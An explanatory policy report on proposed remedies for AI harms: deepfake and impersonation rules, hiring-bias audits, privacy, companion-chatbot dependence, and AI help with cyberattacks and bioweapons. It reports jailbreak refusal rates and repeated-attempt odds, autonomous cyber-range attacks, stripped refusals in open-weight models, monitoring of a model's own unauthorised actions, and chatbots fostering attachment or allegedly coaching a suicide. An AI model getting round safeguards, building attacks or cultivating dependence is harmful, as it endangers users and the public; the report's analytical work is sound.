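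The FTC began by sending warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reports. It has also asked platforms to store digital fingerprints of removed images so that software can block them if they reappear, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026).

The American law can help a victim even when the tool's maker is abroad, but she must first find the image and report it. The European ban could stop the image from being made, if authorities can enforce it. The two approaches complement each other, but there is no good evidence yet that either has reduced the number of victims.

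### Checks against impersonation

The most practical defences against fraud work even if the target cannot tell whether AI is involved. A person who gets an urgent request for money can hang up and call back on a number they already have, as Veriff's deepfake expert advised in CBS News. Companies can require a second person to approve large payments. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Calling head office could have exposed the fraud.

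Banks in Britain and the euro area check whether the name a customer enters matches the receiving account. British banks must also reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Name checks don't help if the victim knowingly pays a stranger, and neither measure covers cash or gift cards.

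American telephone companies digitally sign calls to confirm that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but doesn't show who is speaking. In 2024, US regulators ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices generally need the recipient's prior consent, but criminals will probably ignore this rule. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against advertising systems that help impersonation scams find victims, Newsroom America reports.

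### Free-speech objections

Laws on deepfakes can restrict satire and other lawful speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a maker of parody videos sued. In an earlier ruling, the judge had found that the required disclaimer would fill the entire screen in his videos. Supporters of disclosure can reply that a short, legible label leaves the message intact, and that American political ads already have to identify their sponsors.

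Bans on tools raise a similar problem. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, has sued to block the law. Masnick (*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, 2026) condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad. A narrower law would answer much of this objection. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act, for example, does not cover images of adults that are a matter of public concern.

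Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object more to the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline. Platforms risk a fine for wrongly keeping an image up but not for removing a lawful one, so their safest choice is to remove almost anything reported. Defenders of the deadline reply that copies spread within hours, and that a valid request must include a signature and a statement of good faith. American copyright law lets uploaders contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress could add both protections to the Act without making victims wait longer.

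## What is proposed against biased decisions, loss of privacy and dependence on chatbots?

AI products can also harm people when nobody sets out to misuse them. An employer's software can reject good applicants because of their sex or race, a model can reveal someone's address, and a teenager can become so attached to a chatbot that they lose touch with friends and family. Most proposed remedies would impose legal duties on the companies that make or use such products.

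### How a system comes to treat groups unequally

Hiring and lending systems learn from records of past decisions or their results. If managers used to prefer men, software that imitates their choices will prefer men too. Deleting sex and race from the records may not help, because other details can reveal them. In a segregated city, a home address is a good clue to race. Illinois therefore bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

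More accurate predictions can widen disparities between racial groups if some groups gain more from the added accuracy than others. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites research on credit markets in which machine learning had this effect.

People also disagree about what fair treatment is. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups and can predict perfectly who will repay.

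| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Rule 1: loans if the bank approves exactly those people | 60 | 30 |
| Rule 2: loans if the bank approves the same number from each group | 45 | 45 |
| Reliable applicants refused under rule 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Borrowers who default under rule 2 | 0 | 15 |

Rule 1 treats people alike if they are equally likely to repay, but members of group A get twice as many loans. Rule 2 gives both groups the same approval rate, but the bank refuses 15 reliable people from group A and lends to 15 people from group B who will default. Those defaults harm the borrowers as well as the bank. The bank could satisfy both definitions only by ignoring whether people will repay, for instance by drawing lots.

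Choosing between the rules is a moral and legal decision that depends partly on why the repayment rates differ. If group B earns less because of past discrimination, rule 1 carries the effects of that discrimination into lending. If the bank's records are wrong about group B, rule 1 is inaccurate.

### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models with a method that economists have long used on employers. They created pairs of fictional applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They gave each model 24,024 such pairs alongside real entry-level job adverts and prompted it for a "yes" or "no" on whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

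The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12% of all pairs. A large field experiment with American employers had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names after a correction for the number of tests. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

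The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

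Gao and colleagues think that developers may have overcorrected for the old bias when training some models, but did not test this explanation. They consider a preference in either direction unfair.

Their test used bare models and a single set of instructions, while commercial hiring software adds its own instructions and scoring. The wording of a job advert can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that in six open-weight models, adverts written in assertive, competitive language lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded exclusionary language greatly lowered the scores of non-white candidates. However, most of the effect came from explicit labels of the candidate's sex or race, which real CVs rarely include.

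The two audits found bias in different directions, but both suggest that the direction can change when a supplier switches models or an employer rewrites an advert. A year-old audit may therefore reveal little about a tool's current bias.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the longest-running test of compulsory bias audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

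The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's selection rate is 40% and the men's 50%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and employers do not have to act on a bad result (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

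For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule people. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these, and two companies could use identical software while only one needs an audit. An employer with poor audit results also has a reason not to publish them, since they could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

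Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 existing audits and found that 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The audits also have serious gaps. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit may include little or nothing about its own hiring. Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case they generated the scores at random.

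Most audit reports also lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group and found that 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

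The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

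The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or study why it received so few complaints. Their company, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The city has since appointed a tougher commissioner and created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

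This is evidence against the law's design more than against audits in general. The method for comparing groups is simple, but employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and the law relied on job seekers to complain about software they couldn't see. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits and a standard format, which would at least make missing and outdated audits easier to spot.

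### Europe, Colorado and the courts

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, credit scoring and several other sensitive uses as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most developers may certify their own compliance, so the Act will not usually require an outside audit of a hiring tool. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess the effect on people's rights before using a high-risk system, but most private employers need not.

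The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards were not ready. The delay may give companies clearer instructions, but until the duties start, applicants have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

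Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The law would have required companies to assess the impact of their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Industry opposed it, xAI sued, and the federal government moved to join the lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. Because the law never took effect, there will be no evidence from Colorado on whether yearly impact assessments work.

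Colorado's replacement AI law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about, for example, a job, loan or home. They must explain a refusal and the system's part in it within 30 days. The person can then correct false data and ask for a review by someone with the authority to overrule the system, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). For now, a court order bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement, and National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes that nobody else can enforce the law.

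A good law would require both explanations of individual decisions and figures for whole groups. An explanation helps someone whose file contains another person's debt. It helps a woman much less if a tool rejected her because it favours men, since she sees only her own result. That pattern is visible only in figures for whole groups, which New York City's audits are supposed to provide.

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such figures. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. But the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that allege unequal effects rather than intent to discriminate. Illinois and New York State, by contrast, have explicitly made unequal effects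 grounds for a claim.

### Loss of privacy

Language models can memorise parts of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Models can also infer facts that nobody has published. Robin Staab and colleagues tested this on real Reddit profiles in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), and the best model identified traits such as location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy. For instance, a remark about waiting to make a "hook turn" suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

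The main remedies proposed for loss of privacy are consent rules, deletion rights and data minimisation (collecting and keeping only the data a service needs). Consent rules let people refuse before a company trains AI on their data, but European law allows training on personal data without consent if the company has a strong enough legitimate interest. In 2025, Meta began using public posts by adult Europeans who had not objected, including those who had missed the notice.

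Personal data is easy to delete from a database but hard to remove from a trained model, because the information is spread across billions of numbers. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without that data, which is expensive. Data minimisation avoids this problem for any data the developer never collects. But even if one company deletes data or collects less of it, a model can still infer private facts from posts that people leave public.

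Data minimisation also conflicts with bias testing, as the gaps in New York's audits show. An auditor cannot compare racial groups if nobody recorded the applicants' race. The EU's AI Act allows developers, under strict conditions, to process such sensitive data to detect bias. A sensible arrangement is to give the data to the auditor but not to the people who make hiring decisions.

### Do chatbots make people lonely?

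Many users find it comforting that a companion chatbot is always available and rarely disagrees, but some become dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Users of the companion app Replika reported intense feelings of loss when the company changed or ended the relationship.

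*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports a four-week experiment with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

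Participants chose how long to talk, so the link between longer chatbot use and loneliness doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, though news reports often present it that way. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the four weeks could reflect a wider trend, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out.

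That later trial assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion bot or, as a comparison group, to play word games, for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on their social lives, but the heaviest users spend far more than ten minutes a day with chatbots.

The evidence on chatbot design is stronger. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, adjusting a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached and more eager for AI companionship. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. This is good evidence that design can cause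 attachment, but not that attachment leads to serious harm.

All three studies recruited adults, but the greatest concern is for children, who may find it harder to tell simulated affection from real affection. In a Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide. Such cases show why safeguards are urgent, but they can't establish how often chatbots contribute to a death.

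### Rules for companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires platforms to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to remind minors every three hours. Companies must also try to prevent content about self-harm and refer suicidal users to crisis services, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect kids from risks of AI chatbots* (2025). James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, dismissed the law as a "Nothing Burger". Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that Newsom signed a stronger law in September 2026, which makes developers assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

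New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars chatbots from claiming to be human, suggesting a personal relationship, flattering the user or encouraging secrecy when the user is under 18. The law covers most general chatbots as well as companion apps, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

China's rules apply to adults too. Since 15 July 2026, services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" have had to detect distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use, Xinhua (2026) reports. The rules exclude tools for customer service, education and work. Providers must also give users an easy way to leave a conversation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments and extra protection for elderly users among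 the requirements.

| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Keep risky features away from children | Companies must collect proof of age from adults too |
| Reminders that the chatbot is a machine | Correct a false belief | Many attached users already know |
| Crisis protocols | Direct suicidal users to human help | Miss people who hide their distress, and do little about dependence |
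| Design limits | Remove the features that encourage attachment | Terms such as "flattery" are hard to define |
| Liability | Pay victims and give companies a reason to be careful | Comes after the harm, and causation is hard to prove |

Design limits have the best evidence, because the trials by Kirk and colleagues tested the kind of chatbot behaviour that New York restricts. Participants in those trials became attached even though they knew they were talking to a machine, which suggests that reminders alone will do little to prevent attachment. Crisis protocols are still worth having because they are inexpensive and are meant to prevent the most serious harm.

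States differ on who can sue AI companies. California's 2025 law lets injured people sue, while New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026). Existing consumer protection laws may also apply, and eight states sued OpenAI under their own in October 2026.

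### Objections on privacy and access

A company can't identify the children among its users without checking everybody. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to prove age, at least one of which can't rely solely on government ID, and to delete the data after use. Deletion matters because data collected for age checks is a target for thieves. In 2025 hackers stole images from a contractor that handled age appeals for the chat platform Discord, which said that about 70,000 users' ID photos might have been exposed.

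Crisis protocols raise another privacy problem, since a company has to monitor intimate conversations to detect distress. New York bars chatbots from using what a minor said about health or personal life in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This protects privacy and makes a chatbot less like a friend. Read literally, it could also prevent a chatbot from taking into account that a child mentioned suicide the day before, so the state's detailed rules should make an exception.

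The industry group Tech:NYC calls the wording of New York's law vague and says that children should not lose tools that help them learn, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*. The objection has some force, because a maths tutor that praises a correct answer might count as flattering the child, and a cautious company could block everyone under 18. China's exemption for education avoids much of this problem, though a company could try to pass off a companion app as a tutor.

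Companies may also respond to new rules by shutting features down. Before China's rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents, the South China Morning Post reported. The Replika research suggests that suddenly losing a chatbot can distress people who have become dependent on it, so regulators should require companies to give notice and phase features out gradually.

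## What is proposed against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons?

Hacking ranked first among the risks in the Ipsos poll, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the Delphi experts' concerns. Some proposals are meant to stop AI models from helping attackers. Others make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching software sooner. A third group limits the damage after an attack.

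### Why uplift matters more than information

The danger a chatbot adds depends on its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with it than with an internet search. A chatbot that repeats a page from a textbook adds little danger, because anyone can read the textbook. But a chatbot can provide uplift without revealing any secret, for example by spotting a beginner's mistake and explaining how to correct it. A test that only searches the chatbot's answers for dangerous facts would not detect this kind of help.

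Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, then comparing how many in each group complete a task. If 15 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or 1.5-fold. The ratio can mislead when a task is very hard, since going from one success in a million to two doubles the success rate. The risk also grows if AI leads more people to try, even if each person's chance of success stays the same.

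### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

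Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% of people to finish with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

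Because completion rates were low, Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7%, which would mean that AI hinders them, to 26%.

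AI seemed to help people make progress even when they didn't finish. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices needed demonstrations of the manual work more than written instructions.

### How developers judge newer models

Developers decide how much protection a model needs by comparing its test results with thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The cyber wording below paraphrases OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* and *Path to Astra* (2026). A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

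| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can build working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions | The model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help |

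Results from tests of biological knowledge are more alarming than those from the laboratory trial. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models now exceed PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. A small trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 assessed only written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people who used the model scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average for people with only the internet.

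Hong and colleagues cite assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 as evidence that models do well on tests of knowledge. Those assessments cover newer models than the trial did, but a model that answers expert questions may still do little to help a novice who cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

Neither kind of evidence establishes how large the risk is now. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists, but it is a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with a late-2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. A larger trial with current models would help most, but it would take months, and developers would probably release new models before it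 ended.

### What the cyber tests show

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, so testers usually measure how far it gets without human help. AISI gives models short tasks that each test one skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the model has to break into step by step.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The simulated company had weak defences, and AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find.

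Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and they show consistency on only one network. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

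Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

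The test could also understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI expects that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The same report says AISI tested what the models could do alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, seven months after releasing the first model it treated as High. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Models may have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 recent flaws, and Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working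 attacks.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, is more cautious. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, and they may not mean the same thing by "hardened". The classification is best read as OpenAI's judgement that Astra needs stricter safeguards, since "Critical" has no independent definition that an outsider could check.

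Evidence from real attacks is less detailed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that organisations notified the NCSC of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. It also reports that one major attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but it suggests that attackers are already using models that cannot carry out a whole attack alone.

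### Refusals, filters and vetted users

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that scan conversations for misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

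Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer is rarely enough for an attack. The calculation mainly shows why developers need to monitor accounts as well as refuse requests, so that they can restrict an account before the tenth attempt. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. It also monitors for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on legitimate users. Security staff need to look for flaws in their own systems, and their requests can resemble an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

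Restricted access is meant to reduce this conflict by giving vetted defenders more access than the public. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction applies only to those functions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a general release of the model to paying ChatGPT users and through cloud services, so the public version is only as safe as its refusals and filters. Vetting also favours large companies that can easily prove who they are. The volunteers who maintain widely used free software may find this harder, although many companies depend on their code.

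### Protecting the weights

All these controls fail if someone steals the model's trained parameters, or weights. A thief could run the model privately, remove its refusals and share it. Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND. They also described five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand operations by the most capable states.

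Common measures against theft of a model's weights include limiting how many employees can copy them and keeping them on isolated computers. These measures slow down a developer's own researchers, so companies in a race have a reason to skimp on them. There is a good case for a legal minimum, because theft would harm people who have no say in how much a company spends on security.

### Screening DNA orders

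Making a virus takes physical materials as well as knowledge. Laboratories can buy synthetic DNA from specialised suppliers, which can refuse a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer has used. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the screening from a supplier's point of view. The company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use.

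Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from the others. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

The White House issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026 that applies only to recipients of federal money for life-science research, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* These recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers whose screening software has passed NIST's checks. The suppliers must also verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, and buyers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.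 It takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a serious gap because a would-be attacker does not need a federal grant. Some suppliers may screen every customer anyway, but they are not required to. A Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

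Even a national law would leave out foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread if suppliers abroad had to follow them to sell in the United States. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Established suppliers would gain if the law imposed their existing costs on cheaper rivals, although that does not make their argument wrong.

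Laboratory evidence suggests that screening can keep up with AI, at least for now. In *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, but it costs little compared with a pandemic and places little burden on honest customers.

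### Repairing software faster

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from October 2026 in which an open-weight model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days.

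Many organisations cannot install updates that fast. A hospital has to check that an update will not disrupt its equipment, and some old systems receive no updates at all. The NCSC recommends taking systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them, which may mean replacing expensive machinery.

Better basic security would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Known protections, such as passkeys and tested backups, address several of these weaknesses, but getting organisations to adopt them is difficult, even after years of similar advice. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher rules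 for essential services and penalise those that do not comply.

### Preparing for an outbreak

Public-health preparedness helps limit the harm from biological attacks, natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, though it does not prevent an attack. It includes testing waste water for early signs of disease, storing protective equipment and developing vaccines faster. Early detection matters because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every week, health officials who notice an outbreak three weeks sooner face an eighth as many cases.

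Governments and vaccine developers aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that meeting this goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of one disease, so it shows how valuable speed could be but not whether 100 days is achievable. An attacker might also release something that no vaccine works against. Despite these limits, preparedness is worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon.

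### The dispute over open-weight models

Refusals, account monitoring and vetted access all require the developer to keep control of the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

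AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose weights stay private. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the longer simulated attacks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a slightly larger figure, but it used a different index, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened again.

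Restricting access to a model gives defenders extra time only until open-weight models catch up. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with Astra's cyber abilities will be available to everyone between early January and early April 2027. If defenders need one month to get through vetting, two months to find and repair flaws with the restricted model, and two more to install the repairs everywhere, they need five months in total.

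| Gap | Time defenders need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | Systems remain exposed for 1 month |
| 7 months | 5 months | Defenders finish 2 months early |

Cutting installation time to one month would remove the exposure in the first case. Restricting access therefore helps much more when organisations repair software quickly, and hardly at all when they delay. The calculation assumes that nobody steals the weights or gets past the safeguards in the meantime. AISI also cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

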